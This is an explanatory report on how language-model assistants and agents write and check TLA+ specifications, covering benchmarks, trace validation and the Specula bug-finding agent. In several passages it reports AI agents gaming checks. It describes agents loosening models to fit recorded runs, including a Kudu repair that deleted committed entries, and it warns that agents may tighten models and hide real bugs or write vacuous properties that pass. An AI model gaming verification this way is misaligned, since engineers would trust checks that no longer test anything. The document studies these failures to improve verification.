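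Each language model read a description of about 90 words and wrote one specification, without using tools or seeing the configuration file. The researchers ran TLC on the specification with the original configuration file and counted it as correct if TLC finished without an error.

| Language model | Parsed | Correct | Correct when given the names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87% | 16% | 26% |
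| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 10% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 29% | 1% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23% | 0% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 7% | 1% | 3% |

A configuration file refers to constants and properties by name, so a specification that uses different names can fail even if its logic is right. In one example, GPT-5 and other models had to specify a 12-hour clock. One answer had the right logic but declared a constant `Hrs` for the permitted hours, and TLC could not start because the configuration gave `Hrs` no value. Mismatches like this made up 174 of the 270 failures of the three strongest models. When the researchers supplied the names and asked again, the number of correct answers rose only from 30 to 56 out of 300, so many of the files with wrong names evidently contained other mistakes too.

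Problem difficulty mattered more. The three strongest language models were correct on 25% of the basic problems, which have a single process and simple data, and on 2% of the intermediate and advanced ones. Multi-process designs start at the intermediate level, so the 2% figure is more relevant to distributed software, though it is based on only four correct answers.

An answer can be marked correct even if its property is weaker than the original, because the configuration supplies only the property's name and the language model's own file defines the property.

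### Why one benchmark gives four scores

Bisharat and colleagues make this problem their main subject. They report four scores for the three strongest language models together, each under a different grading rule:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| TLC passes, with the names supplied | 18.7% |
| TLC passes, with the names withheld | 10.0% |
| The names are withheld, the model moves, and the property restricts its behaviour | 4.0% |
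| The property also survives a mutation test, in place of the previous condition | 1.7% |

The first score comes from a new set of answers, and the other three all come from the same 300 answers. The score falls from 10.0% to 4.0% because only 12 of the 30 answers that passed checked anything about behaviour. Of the other 18, nine never left their starting state, and nine checked only that variables had values of the right type, as if `NeverBothOn` merely required `p` to be "on" or "off".

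The 1.7% is much harder to interpret because the mutation rule has a flaw. The rule replaces each checked invariant with `TRUE`, runs TLC again, and counts the original invariant as useful if the new run fails. But an invariant doesn't affect which states TLC visits. TLC only evaluates it in each state, and `TRUE` can never be violated. A file that passed before should therefore pass again, however good its invariant was. The rule would label `NeverBothOn` vacuous even in a sound repair of the controller pair.

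Of the 18 passing answers with an invariant to replace, five failed the second run. The benchmark's clock suggests how this could happen, because it uses one formula, `HCini`, as both the invariant and the definition of the starting states. If the test replaces that definition with `TRUE`, the clock has no starting hour and TLC stops with an error. The second run then fails because the mutation broke the model, so the failure is not evidence of whether the invariant was useful.

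The remaining 12 passes checked only temporal properties, which the rule can't handle, so the benchmark scored them as not surviving. Bisharat and colleagues call the 1.7% a conservative lower bound for this reason. But even the five survivors may have had useless invariants, so the true rate could be below 1.7%. The 4.0% is the better estimate of how often a single attempt produced a useful check. For future work, the team proposes altering the reference specification and requiring the checker to detect the change, which would avoid the flaw.

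### What a single attempt misses

An engineer using an assistant for design work will rarely stop at the first error message. Of the 270 failures in TLA+-Bench, 256 were syntax errors, mismatched names or malformed temporal formulas. The repair loop handles these errors best, and a mismatch with a hidden configuration can't arise when the assistant writes its own configuration. Only three answers got far enough to violate an invariant, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well an agent would use a counterexample.

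The scores are also dated. The researchers queried the three strongest language models in July 2026, but all three came out in 2025. By late October 2026, four newer systems, including Claude Opus 5.5, had scored 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of formally verified mathematical proofs. Nobody seems to have published TLA+-Bench scores for that generation. The nearest newer result is for *TLA-Prover*, which the Loyola group trained on TLC's verdicts. It scored 30% on a different set of problems. Current assistants would very probably score much higher than 16%, especially with tools.

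Tools do less to improve the quality of the specifications that pass. In TLA+-Bench, 18 of the 30 passing specifications checked nothing about behaviour, even though the language models did not receive TLC's results and so could not revise their work to pass. An agent that keeps editing until the errors stop can easily remove them by writing a model whose state never changes or a weak property.

Both Loyola tests may also be easier than real design work. They draw on public specifications, and as the SIGOPS post points out, asking a language model for a well-known protocol is close to asking it to recall its training data. In the TLA+-Bench evaluation, GPT-5 wrote the descriptions given to the language models from the finished specifications. An engineer designing a new protocol has no finished specification, and the description will have gaps.

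### Repairing a protocol from counterexamples

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the whole loop on 48 design tasks. Each task was to design a protocol for several AI agents to share resources such as laboratory instruments or build servers. The agents run independently and wait for one another's messages, so the hazards are the same as in any distributed system.

Claude Opus 4.6 first turns the task description into a list of participants, locks and message channels, and a script checks the list for consistency. Claude then writes each participant's steps in PlusCal, a notation closer to ordinary programming that a tool translates into TLA+. TLC checks the same main properties every time:

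- The protocol never deadlocks.
- No two participants hold the same lock.
- No participant still holds a lock at the end.
- No message is left unread at the end.

When TLC finds a violation, Claude receives the counterexample and edits the steps. It does not change the list of participants, locks and channels, so it can't remove a violation by deleting a channel.

Thirty of the 48 protocols passed at the first attempt, and the rest passed after one to four repairs. First attempts succeeded on 14 of the 16 easy tasks but only 4 of the 16 hard ones. These rates aren't comparable with those on TLA+-Bench, because Claude had a prepared framework to fill in and did not have to guess names or devise properties. Of the 29 repairs, 20 addressed deadlocks and only 3 addressed syntax errors.

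The deadlocks were easy to miss in review. In one protocol that Xia and colleagues describe, a reviewer stops work after three approvals. If a failed build then sends a developer back for another review, the developer waits forever. In the repaired version, the reviewer continues until every developer has reported being finished.

Another repair shows the limits of the four properties. A developer held the repository's lock while waiting for the build server, and a second agent held the build server's lock while waiting for the repository. Claude removed the deadlock by letting each agent take only one of the locks. The repaired protocol is wrong if either agent ever needs both at once, and checking the four properties would not reveal that error.

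Timeouts caused more trouble than counterexamples. Five repairs followed searches that were too large to finish, so Claude had no faulty run to work from. It instead shortened the message queues or simplified how agents retry, although the simulated agents went on retrying as before. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that such repairs can drift away from the task. Thales's engineers missed a bug in the same way when they simplified a special case out of their railway model. In simulations of 15 protocols, the verified versions got stuck in 14.1% of runs, compared with 31.1% for the unverified versions. The benefit was uneven among protocols that had timed out, and one showed none.

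Some verified protocols still got stuck when run because the agents received the checked steps only as instructions. A monitor blocked messages on undeclared channels but did not enforce the order of the steps.

TraceFix also doesn't check liveness properties. Xia and colleagues left them out because some endless loops are legitimate, such as when a reviewer keeps rejecting poor work. A safety-critical design usually can't allow such loops. Two controllers that offered each other control forever, with neither accepting, would pass all four checks even though neither was running the plant. An engineer using this method for the controller pair would have to add `PlantIsRun`, along with fairness assumptions that the equipment meets.

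## Modelling existing code and testing the model against it

If the software already exists, an assistant can derive the model from the code. The code answers many questions that a design document leaves open, such as whether a crashed controller can restart, but it contains far more detail than TLC can handle. The assistant therefore has to decide which details to omit and which operations to treat as a single step. Engineers can test those decisions by recording the program's behaviour and comparing it with the model.

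### How much belongs in one step

A step in TLA+ is atomic, which means that nothing else can happen partway through it. Code seldom offers that guarantee. If the real backup starts up in one function and switches on in another, a closer model of the controller pair would split `BackupTakesOver` in two:

```
BackupStarts ==
  /\ b = "off"
  /\ (link = "down" \/ p = "off")
  /\ b' = "starting"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<p, link>>

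BackupSwitchesOn ==
  /\ b = "starting"
  /\ b' = "on"
  /\ UNCHANGED <<p, link>>
```

If a failed link can also recover, this version includes the run in which the backup switches on after the heartbeats have returned, which the single-step version leaves out. The finer model has only 12 conceivable states instead of eight, but in a large system such splits multiply the number of states.

*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (Ouyang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured both sides of this trade-off on ZooKeeper, a service that other distributed systems use to coordinate their work. When a new leader takes over, each follower has to record the new epoch (the number of the leadership period) and adopt the leader's transaction history. The published protocol requires a follower to do both atomically. The Java code first records the epoch, then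 queues the missing transactions for another thread to write to disk, and finally sends an acknowledgement. The project's existing TLA+ specification modelled all of this as one step. A follower running the code can crash partway through and restart with the new epoch but the old history, a state missing from the specification.

The team split the step into three and gave the disk-writing thread a step of its own. To keep the search manageable, they merged the eight steps of choosing a leader, which they weren't testing, into one. The merged step may leave out only variables that no other part of the model depends on, and it must change the shared variables exactly as the eight steps did. The team sketched a proof that, under these conditions, the part under test behaves as it did before. They then ran five versions of the model for ZooKeeper 3.7.0, with three servers, two transactions, and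 at most two crashes and two network partitions.

| Choosing a leader | Copying transactions | First violation | States searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight steps | Coarse | None in 24 hours, search unfinished | 2.27 billion |
| One step | Coarse | None, search finished in 12 minutes | 17.6 million |
| One step | Split | After 75 seconds | 2.2 million |
| One step | Split, with threads | After 11 seconds | 77,179 |
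| Eight steps | Split, with threads | After 8.5 hours | 968 million |

The second row is worrying because TLC finished its search without finding an error in a version of ZooKeeper that could lose data. In the later version 3.9.1, the team found six severe bugs, five of which appeared only with the finer steps.

Ouyang and colleagues decide where a step ends by what other threads or machines can see. A step begins by reading something they can change, computes privately, and ends by writing something visible to them. An assistant can apply this rule to code, and an engineer can check the result by asking which lines each step covers.

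Leaving a whole component out of a model needs the same care. *How we use formal modeling, lightweight simulations, and chaos testing* (Parthiban, Nalla and Wat-Kim, 2024) describes a model of Courier, a message queue at the monitoring company Datadog. The model represented the underlying database as a single variable that changes atomically. TLC searched 5.5 million states and found no lost messages. When the engineers then thought through whether their code agreed with the model, they found a class of bugs in how Courier handled the database's concurrent transactions, which the model had abstracted away. An assistant's list of modelling decisions should therefore include whatever the model leaves out, so that reviewers know what to test by other means.

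### Replaying a recorded run

Trace validation tests a model against the code's recorded behaviour. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe the procedure:

1. Instrument the code. Programmers add a log statement wherever the program changes something others can see, for example when it sends a message, takes a shared lock or writes to disk.
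2. Record runs with varied delays and faults, and merge the machines' logs in an order that respects cause and effect.
3. Map each logged event to a step of the model, and each logged value to a variable.
4. Replay the log in TLC, which looks for a run of the model that matches every line.
5. If there is no such run, find the line where the longest partial match ends.

The first task can be small. *Validating System Executions with the TLA+ Tools* (Chamayou, Loillier and colleagues, 2024) reports 11 log statements in etcd's Raft code and 15 in CCF, the Microsoft platform behind the Azure Confidential Ledger service.

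For the controller pair, the backup might write a log line each time it switches on and note whether heartbeats were arriving at that moment. With the original one-step takeover, the trace specification could look like this, where `Log` is the list of recorded lines:

```
VARIABLE i
Heartbeat == link = "up" /\ p = "on"

Logged ==
  /\ i <= Len(Log)
  /\ Log[i].event = "BackupOn"
  /\ Log[i].heartbeat = Heartbeat
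  /\ BackupTakesOver
  /\ i' = i + 1

Unlogged  == (LinkFails \/ PrimaryCrashes) /\ i' = i
TraceInit == Init /\ i = 1
TraceNext == Logged \/ Unlogged
```

The variable `i` is the number of the next log line to match. `Logged` permits a takeover only if that line records one, and then advances `i`. The backup can't distinguish a broken link from a dead primary and logs neither, so `Unlogged` lets TLC insert those faults wherever they help match the log.

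The engineer turns off the deadlock check, since many partial matches cannot be extended, and has TLC check the invariant `i <= Len(Log)`. A violation here means that TLC has matched the whole log, and the counterexample is the matching run. If the search ends without a violation, no run of the model fits the log. TLC then has no single counterexample to print, but the TLA+ debugger can stop at the end of the longest partial match.

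The `heartbeat` field lets TLC catch a software fault that makes the backup switch on while heartbeats are arriving. The log line has `heartbeat` set to true, but `BackupTakesOver` requires it to be false, so TLC rejects the log. Without this field, TLC would accept the same faulty run, because the log would also be consistent with a link failure just beforehand. Cirstea and colleagues warn that sparse logs can cause such false acceptances. Sparse logs can also make the search much larger. For a 90-line log of a commit protocol with 16 participants, TLC needed 91 states when the log contained everything. When the log contained only event names, TLC's usual search didn't finish within an hour.

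A log can be rejected for several reasons, and an assistant has to tell them apart. Sometimes the code is wrong, as in a program that Cirstea and colleagues discuss. Its coordinator waits until all participants are ready to commit a transaction, but it counts their messages without checking who sent them. If one participant repeats its message after a timeout, the coordinator counts it twice and may commit too early. Sometimes the model is too strict. One specification forbade a machine from sending a message to itself, which the program did harmlessly. The program and the model may also divide the same work into different steps. Raft programs often update the election period and append new entries together, while the Raft specification has a step for each. The trace specification can then combine the two steps, which also documents the difference.

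Chamayou and colleagues report such divergences in all seven systems they examined. At CCF, the engineers corrected their model until it accepted the logs of the existing tests, then had TLC search it. TLC found violations in runs that no test had produced, and the engineers turned the counterexamples into new tests, which failed on the real code. In one case, a leader that had received rejections from its followers could treat log entries as committed before that was safe. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Kuppe et al., 2024) reports six bugs found this way before they could affect production.

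### What an accepted log leaves open

Trace validation suits safety properties because it tests whether the model permits what the code does. If the model permits everything the code can do, then whatever never happens in the model never happens in the code either. But each log covers one run, and no set of tests covers every run. If no test breaks and restores the link, accepted logs provide no evidence that the model handles this case correctly.

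Trace validation also can't show that the model excludes behaviour the code can't produce. A model in which any variable could take any value at any time would accept every log. Extra behaviour usually produces false alarms when TLC checks the properties, and somebody will investigate those, but it can also hide a fault. Suppose an assistant's model of the controller pair includes a step in which a crashed primary restarts, with a fairness assumption that it eventually does, while the real primary stays off until a technician arrives. `PlantIsRun` would then pass even if the backup never took over. Every recorded log would still fit the model, because a matching run doesn't have to include the restart step.

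This is a particular problem when an assistant repairs the model by itself. Removing a condition from a step can never make the model match a log less well, so an assistant that repairs the model only to get logs accepted will tend to produce one that permits too much. Checking the properties after each repair helps counteract this, since looser models tend to violate them, but it would not catch the invented restart.

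Engineers can catch that kind of error by reversing the comparison, taking runs from the model and forcing the code to follow them. *Conformance Checking at MongoDB* (Davis, 2025) describes a case where this worked well. MongoDB's software for mobile devices had rules for merging conflicting edits to a list, which an engineer translated from C++ into TLA+. TLC then listed every run for three participants making one edit each to a three-element list, and a program turned the 4,913 runs into tests that together exercised every branch of the merging code. The handwritten tests had reached 21% of the branches, and millions of runs of a fuzzer, which feeds a program random input, had reached 92%. MongoDB has since generated tens of thousands of tests in the same way for its storage engine.

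Testing a model against code is harder when several machines and threads interact, because the test has to control the order in which they act. Ouyang and colleagues built a coordinator that holds back each operation in ZooKeeper until its turn comes. If the model takes a step and the code does not take it within 50 seconds, the coordinator reports a discrepancy. A test of the invented restart would fail in this way. The coordinator follows a random sample of the model's runs, so it too can miss discrepancies.

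Checking can also continue after deployment, when the system meets conditions that nobody tested. *Building Reliable Distributed Systems* (Ding, 2026) presents Ellsberg, a tool that monitors the messages a running process sends and receives, and reports any outgoing message that no run of the specification could explain. Ellsberg needs no access to the program's internal state, and it detected ten bugs in etcd, ZooKeeper and RedisRaft. In a control system, such a report would come too late to stop the first bad command, but it could still trigger a shutdown.

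### Measuring models written from code

SysMoBench measures how well language models write TLA+ specifications of real systems from their source code. It scores the specifications in four phases. The eleven systems range from simple locks in the operating system Asterinas to etcd's Raft code and ZooKeeper's leader election. The team's SIGOPS post reports results for eleven language models as of May 2026.

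| Phase | Requirement | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | The file parses | Near 100% for most |
| Runtime | TLC can run the model without errors | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | The model agrees with recorded runs of the code | About 46% on average for leading models |
| Invariants | The model satisfies properties supplied by the benchmark | About 41% on average for leading models, with a range of 16% to 81% |

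The averages combine very different scores for different systems. Nearly every language model did well on the simple locks. On the distributed systems, some models couldn't get TLC to run, and the rest scored between 10% and 50% on conformance and invariants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25% overall on RedisRaft and on CURP, a protocol for copying data between servers. These figures are for language models without specialized tools, but the Specula agent scored full marks on both of the later phases.

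The scores also don't measure how well a language model chooses the size of the steps in a formal model. The *SysMoBench* paper explains that each task lists the actions the formal model must contain and the details it should omit. For one of the locks, the list requires separate steps for locking and unlocking and excludes debugging code. An engineer working with an unfamiliar codebase would have to write that list or leave it to the assistant.

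The conformance phase uses Transition Validation. The benchmark cuts each recorded run into windows, each containing the state before an action, the action, and the state after it. For each window, TLC checks whether the model's version of the action can lead from the first state to the second. A replay of the whole log stops at the first mismatch, whereas this method continues past mismatches and calculates a separate pass rate for each action. The assistant can then be given the action that is wrong and the state from which it fails.

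An action that never occurs in the recordings gets no windows and therefore no score, as happened with one of the lock operations in Asterinas, which the test run never called. The windows may also contain only part of the state. For Raft, the benchmark represents a server's log by its length and the election period of its last entry, so it can't properly check an action that looks at an entry in the middle. TLC may also fill in the missing values differently for each window, so every window could pass even though no single run of the model fits them all.

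In a March 2026 post about *SysMoBench*, Murat Demirbas, a distributed-systems researcher at MongoDB, strongly recommended the paper but called its conformance score contentious. A generated model may divide the work into different steps from the recorded ones, and the benchmark relies on another language model to match the names. The benchmark's developers had inspected the matches and found them correct. They had also made ten variants of two models known to be correct, with different names and slightly different step sizes, and all ten got full marks. This is reassuring about the matching, but one of the two systems was a simple lock, and the test used correct models, whereas a matching error is more likely when the generated model is badly wrong.

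### Two errors in a model of ZooKeeper

The SIGOPS post looks closely at two mistakes that Claude Sonnet made in modelling ZooKeeper's leader election. In an election, each server collects the others' votes, and a vote can change from one round to the next. The code keeps the votes in a map with one place per sender, so a new vote replaces the sender's old one. Claude's model added each vote to a set. Simplified to a single server's collection, the difference is:

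```
\* Claude's model keeps both votes
recvVotes' = recvVotes \cup {newVote}

\* the code overwrites the old vote
recvVotes' = [recvVotes EXCEPT ![sender] = newVote]
```

In a cluster of three servers, for example, server 1 might vote for server 2, while server 2 votes first for itself and then for server 3. Server 2 now has one supporter in the code, but in Claude's model it still appears to have two, which is a majority. A later step that counts votes could elect server 2 using a vote that no longer exists, and TLC might then report two leaders in a system that can't have them. Collecting all votes in a set is a common pattern in textbooks on formal methods, and it's harmless in a protocol where votes never change.

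The second error concerns `logicalClock`, each server's count of election rounds. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the code first raises the server's count to 2 and then processes the message. Claude turned these two operations into one condition on the step that handles messages:

```
m.electionEpoch <= logicalClock[s]
```

This condition permits the step only if the message comes from the server's current round or an earlier one. If the server is in round 1 and the message is from round 2, the condition is false, so the model can't process a message that the real system handles in every election.

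For safety work, a missing transition is worse than an extra vote, which may cause a false alarm. The missing transition removes part of the system from the search, so TLC can report success without reaching a bug in how servers catch up with a new round.

Ordinary recordings expose both errors because votes and rounds change often. In a window where a vote changes, the recorded state contains one vote from that sender, while the model's contains two. In a window where a server catches up, the model's step isn't possible. But if Claude had written a step that could either replace the old vote or keep it, the vote-change window would have passed, because one outcome matches the recording.

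### Recited models

Both errors come from modelling a typical election instead of following ZooKeeper's code. At the extreme, the assistant reproduces a published model, as Claude did with the Raft paper's specification when asked to model etcd. That specification passed the syntax check and ran in TLC without trouble, as expected of a published specification of a sound protocol. Neither the first two phases of SysMoBench nor the standard Raft invariants can show whether a model follows the code or merely reproduces a published specification.

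A model recited from a paper is dangerous because production systems differ from the published protocol, and bugs tend to occur where they differ. CCF's protocol began as Raft, but in CCF an entry counts as committed only after a later entry containing the leader's signature has also been committed. A leader also updates its record of what it has sent to a follower without waiting for the reply, and steps down if it stops hearing from a majority. Howard and colleagues attribute the bugs they found to interactions between such changes. A model recited from the Raft paper would contain none of these changes, so TLC would almost certainly have found no errors in it.

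Making the assistant work more closely from the code helps somewhat. In the 2025 SysMoBench paper, one agent translated etcd's code statement by statement and then assembled the results into a model. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the conformance score from 7.7% to 15.4%. Both figures are low and out of date, but the comparison suggests that the method matters as well as the language model.

An engineer can also ask the assistant to list the lines of code behind each step of the model and every difference between the model and the published protocol. If the assistant lists no differences for a system that people have been optimizing for years, it has probably recited the protocol instead of modelling the code. Both lists can contain mistakes, so an engineer who knows the code should check them.

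### Keeping the model in step with the code

A model that matches the code may no longer match it after the next change. CCF's developers merge about 16 sets of changes a week into roughly 63,000 lines of C++, so they made trace validation part of continuous integration, the automatic checks that run as the code changes. If a developer changes the protocol without updating the model, the logs stop matching the model as soon as a test exercises the difference.

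MongoDB tried to set up something similar in 2020 and failed. Davis and a colleague wanted to check logs from about 300 existing tests and a fuzzer against a specification of how servers learn which writes are committed. They spent a month finding a way to record a consistent snapshot of a program with many threads, but the logs still never matched the specification. When MongoDB changes leaders, the old leader steps down before the new one takes over, but the specification had both happen at once. The engineers had known about this simplification and tried to work around it with a script that rewrote the logs. They gave up after ten weeks and concluded that they should have made the specification more realistic.

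A language model assistant can do several parts of that project much faster than two engineers did in 2020, including adding log statements, writing the conversion script and revising a specification. It could just as easily have kept improving the script. Davis now recommends resolving every mismatch immediately, in the specification or in the code, and logging events that are easy to observe, such as network messages, to avoid the snapshot problem. Another team, in *Yet more code conformance checking*, avoids logging overhead in production by compiling its log statements only into test builds. At the end of each test, a checker compares the log with the model.

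The model can also help developers judge a change before merging it. Ouyang and colleagues modelled the part of ZooKeeper that a change affected in fine steps and the rest in coarse steps. They examined four proposed fixes for the bugs they had found, revising roughly 100 to 170 lines of the specification for each. TLC found a violation in all four within five minutes. The bugs all involved the same message handler, so a fix for one often left another in place. The team then worked out a fix for all of them, checked it with TLC, and got it merged into ZooKeeper.

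Datadog has gone further in letting assistants produce both the code and the checks. *Closing the verification loop* (Keles, Menon and colleagues, March 2026) describes Helix, a message-streaming system that AI agents wrote under the team's direction. The agents generate TLA+ specifications from the team's written design decisions. Simulation tests of the real code and monitoring of the running system then check the same invariants as the specifications. One simulation revealed that the code discarded part of its log in memory before the change had reached the disk, so a disk fault at that moment lost data. The engineers defined the invariants, strengthened the simulations, set targets and approved changes to the architecture.

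This arrangement keeps the invariants consistent, but it ties the model to the code more loosely than trace validation does. A simulation can confirm that every acknowledged message remains readable without showing that the code follows the steps in the TLA+ specification. Datadog uses the specification mainly to understand the design. Keles and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete invariants can produce "automated confidence in incorrect behavior", and they rely on monitoring in production to reveal the gaps. That is reasonable for a streaming service, but a railway or refinery would need to find the gaps before putting the system into operation.

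Igor Konnov, who leads the development of Apalache, has tried having assistants build the whole connection between model and code. *Interactive symbolic testing with TLA+, Apalache, and LLMs* (Konnov, 2026) presents a method in which a test program uses Apalache to find a step that the model permits, then carries it out on the real system. The program then uses Apalache to check whether the model also permits the system's response, so every exchange tests agreement in both directions.

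Konnov first tried this in October 2025 on TFTP, a simple protocol for transferring files. Konnov wrote the model in 13 hours, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the test program. The model needed many corrections once testing began, some because Konnov had misunderstood the protocol's timeouts. The test program contained bugs and unfinished parts, and debugging it took about a week. The whole project took two weeks and found two bugs in TFTP software.

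In March 2026, Konnov let newer versions of Claude and OpenAI's Codex write both the model and the test program for ZooKeeper. After a week they had covered five protocols. The work lasted about a month, with 239 recorded changes on 28 active days. The later changes included repairs to the component that checks ZooKeeper's responses. Konnov found that the assistants could work alone for an hour or two but sometimes "cut corners badly", so a person had to review and guide them.

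By April the tests had found no bugs in ZooKeeper. The tested parts may be correct, but a model that permits too much would give the same result, as would a test program that skips awkward responses without reporting them. Five of the six bugs that Ouyang's team found depended on crashes between operations or on the order of threads inside one server, which is hard to control from outside. Running Konnov's tests on an old ZooKeeper release that still has those bugs would show whether the tests can detect any of them.

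## Finding bugs with an automated model-checking agent

Konnov's assistants needed a person to review and guide them after an hour or two, while Specula, which dates from July 2026, works alone for several hours. An engineer gives it a repository, and it infers invariants, writes a TLA+ model of the code, and tests the model against recorded runs. It then uses TLC to search for violations and tries to reproduce each one in the real program. *Specula* describes the system as an ordinary coding agent, by default Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, with about 5,500 lines of written instructions and 24,800 lines of supporting code.

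### From the repository to a model

The agent first reads the code, comments, tests, issue reports and revision history, and writes down the invariants that the system should maintain. It must cite evidence for each one. Across the 48 systems that the Specula team checked, it cited code or comments for 87% of the invariants, issue reports and similar discussions for 74%, and documentation for 20%. Only about a fifth of the invariants were rules of a protocol such as Raft, and the rest were specific to the code. Each invariant also comes with a list of the faults under which it must still hold.

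The agent then writes a reference model, which includes everything that any invariant depends on. For Papaya, a hash map that several threads can use at once, the model includes the marker byte and the pointer in each slot, because one invariant is that no entry is ever lost. It omits the hash function, since no invariant depends on it.

A reference model is often too large to search, so Specula derives smaller models from it, one for each scenario that looks risky. The agent must cite evidence for these scenarios too. In the Raft code of the database ScyllaDB, it found that developers had repeatedly fixed how the code handles servers that lose their vote, but had done so inconsistently in different places. For one kind of read, the leader requests acknowledgements only from servers that can vote under the new configuration, but waits for majorities under both the old and new configurations.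 If the old majority depends on the server that has just lost its vote, the read never finishes. The bug was new, and ScyllaDB's developers have confirmed it.

Specula makes a scenario model smaller by limiting how often a step can happen, by merging several steps into one, or by fixing the order of steps. For the controller pair, a limit on crashes would look like this, with the other steps leaving `crashes` unchanged:

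```
CONSTANT CrashLimit
VARIABLE crashes    \* starts at 0

LimitedCrash ==
  /\ crashes < CrashLimit
  /\ PrimaryCrashes
  /\ crashes' = crashes + 1
```

If `CrashLimit` is 0, the primary never crashes, but TLC still finds the violation of `NeverBothOn` in two steps because that run needs only a failed link. The full model permits the same run, so it has the violation too. Setting the limit on link failures to 0, however, would hide the violation, just as deleting `LinkFails` does. A scenario model can therefore reveal bugs in the reference model but can't rule them out.

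### A repair that fitted the recordings

Before searching for bugs, Specula uses trace validation to check that its models allow the behavior recorded when the code ran. If a trace doesn't fit the model, the agent repairs the model or the log statements. It had to repair the model for all 48 systems and the logging for 33 of them.

Left to themselves, agents often loosen the model until it fits the recording, sometimes by copying recorded values into it. In the Raft code of Kudu, a distributed data store, the agent had to model how a follower accepts entries from its leader. The follower should delete later entries from its own log only if they conflict with what the leader sent. The agent's repair made the follower delete them every time, and the model then fitted the recording.

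Suppose a follower holds three committed entries, and a delayed copy of an old message arrives that contains only entry 2. The correct rule deletes entries only when there is a conflict, so the follower, which already has entry 2, changes nothing. Under the agent's rule, the follower deletes entry 3, even though committed entries must be kept, and a different entry could later take its place. TLC caught the mistake when Specula checked the repaired model against State Machine Safety, Raft's rule that two servers never have different entries at a log position that both count as committed.

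Specula always pairs the two checks. Trace validation rejects a model that is too strict to replay the recordings, and the invariants reject a model loose enough to break a known rule. The pairing worked for Kudu because State Machine Safety comes from the published protocol, independently of the recording. A repair that makes the model too loose but breaks no invariant would still pass both checks.

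A repair in the opposite direction, which tightens the model, could do more damage. When an invariant fails, the error may be in either the model or the code, and the Specula team found that agents often can't tell which. An agent that wrongly blames the model will tighten it until the bad state can no longer occur, and the search will then miss the real bug. The team expects trace validation to reject the tightened model, but it will do so only if a recorded run includes the behaviour that the agent removed. Recordings are unlikely to include the rare timing that Specula is meant to find.

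The invariant may also be wrong, and Specula revised invariants in 36 of the 48 systems. One invariant, for the network operating system SONiC, took four revisions. The agent had proposed that a link's two gateways are never both on standby, which is much like requiring `SomeoneOn` in every state of the controller pair. TLC kept finding legitimate exceptions, including a handover in progress and a degraded mode in which neither gateway can take over. Allowing these exceptions makes sense in a network switch, but in a refinery each one would be a period when nobody is running the plant, and an agent that takes the repository as its authority shouldn't be the one to accept it.

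### Replaying a counterexample

Once TLC has found a violation, the agent writes a test that tries to force the real program through the same events in the same order. At first, the test uses only the interface available to ordinary clients. If that fails, the agent adds pauses between the test's calls, then sets up conditions that a fault could have left behind, and finally adds pauses inside the system's own code. The instructions forbid it from loading an illegal state, calling private functions directly or changing the program's logic, because any of these could itself cause the failure.

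The developers of libgomp, which runs parallel programs compiled with GCC, asked the team to check a faster barrier that they had not yet merged. A barrier makes threads wait until all of them have reached the same point. Specula found that when the new barrier moved to its next round, it erased a flag that signals threads to stop. If a cancellation was under way at that moment, some threads stopped and the others continued. Specula also found a deadlock in an older barrier, where one of two ways to wake a thread fails to mark that work is waiting, so the thread can go back to sleep and never wake. The deadlock had been in the code since 2021. It depends on unlucky timing, but Specula reproduced it every time by pausing one thread at the right moment. The patch's developer confirmed both bugs. The check took about six hours of computing and an hour and a half of human review.

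Even after trace validation, 48.8% of the violations that reached replay turned out to be false alarms, while 47.5% were real bugs. Specula used what it learned from the false alarms to correct the model or the invariant.

### Results from 48 systems

Of the 48 systems, 36 were distributed and 12 run several threads on one machine. Specula found 249 bugs in them, of which 207 were new and 42 were known but unfixed. When the paper came out, the team had reported 89 of the bugs to developers, who had confirmed 68 and fixed 24. Two libraries for device security, the research system Autobahn and RabbitMQ's Raft library account for 46 of the 68 confirmed bugs. Developers had confirmed none of the 15 bugs in MongoDB, although the team had reported only about a third of all the bugs it found.

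HashiCorp's Raft library, one of the confirmed projects, had a bug in which a leader with a stalled disk kept sending heartbeats, so the other servers never elected a replacement and the cluster could neither save new data nor recover. The primary controller in the controller pair could fail in the same way if its control program hung while its heartbeats continued. The TLA+ model of the pair doesn't include this fault because it treats any controller that sends heartbeats as working.

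TLC found 200 of the 249 bugs: 187 by searching outwards from the starting states, with a typical counterexample of nine steps, and 13 through long random runs. The agent found the other 49 while reading the code and writing the model, before TLC had run.

A check took 1.4 to 9.9 hours (median 3.7) and cost $19 to $168 in language model use (median $57). Some of the same researchers had spent months writing comparable specifications of ZooKeeper and Asterinas by hand.

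Safety properties made up 99.1% of the invariants. For liveness, Specula relies mostly on TLC's deadlock detection, which detects when a system has stopped, but not when it keeps taking steps without making progress. Specula checks liveness formulas directly only for the few models that TLC can search completely. An engineer who used Specula on the controller pair would need to confirm that `PlantIsRun` was among the properties and that TLC checked it.

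The team reports no false positives. In the 14 systems it checked with the latest version, Specula reported 136 bugs and reproduced all of them, though it saw no serious consequence from two. The lack of false positives mostly reflects Specula's rule of reporting a bug only after reproducing it, and does not measure how many bugs Specula missed. To measure that, the team would have had to run Specula on systems with known bugs and count the ones it failed to find.

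### Plain agents and weaker language models

The team also ran two simpler agents on five of the systems with the same prompts: Claude Code by itself, and Claude Code with the official TLA+ tools and instructions. The team then reran Specula with two weaker language models. The scores in the table use the four phases of SysMoBench.

| Agent | Language model | SysMoBench score | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
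| Specula | Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 62 |
| Specula | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 10 |
| Claude Code with TLA+ tools | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82% | 3 |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 2 |
| Specula | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 0 |

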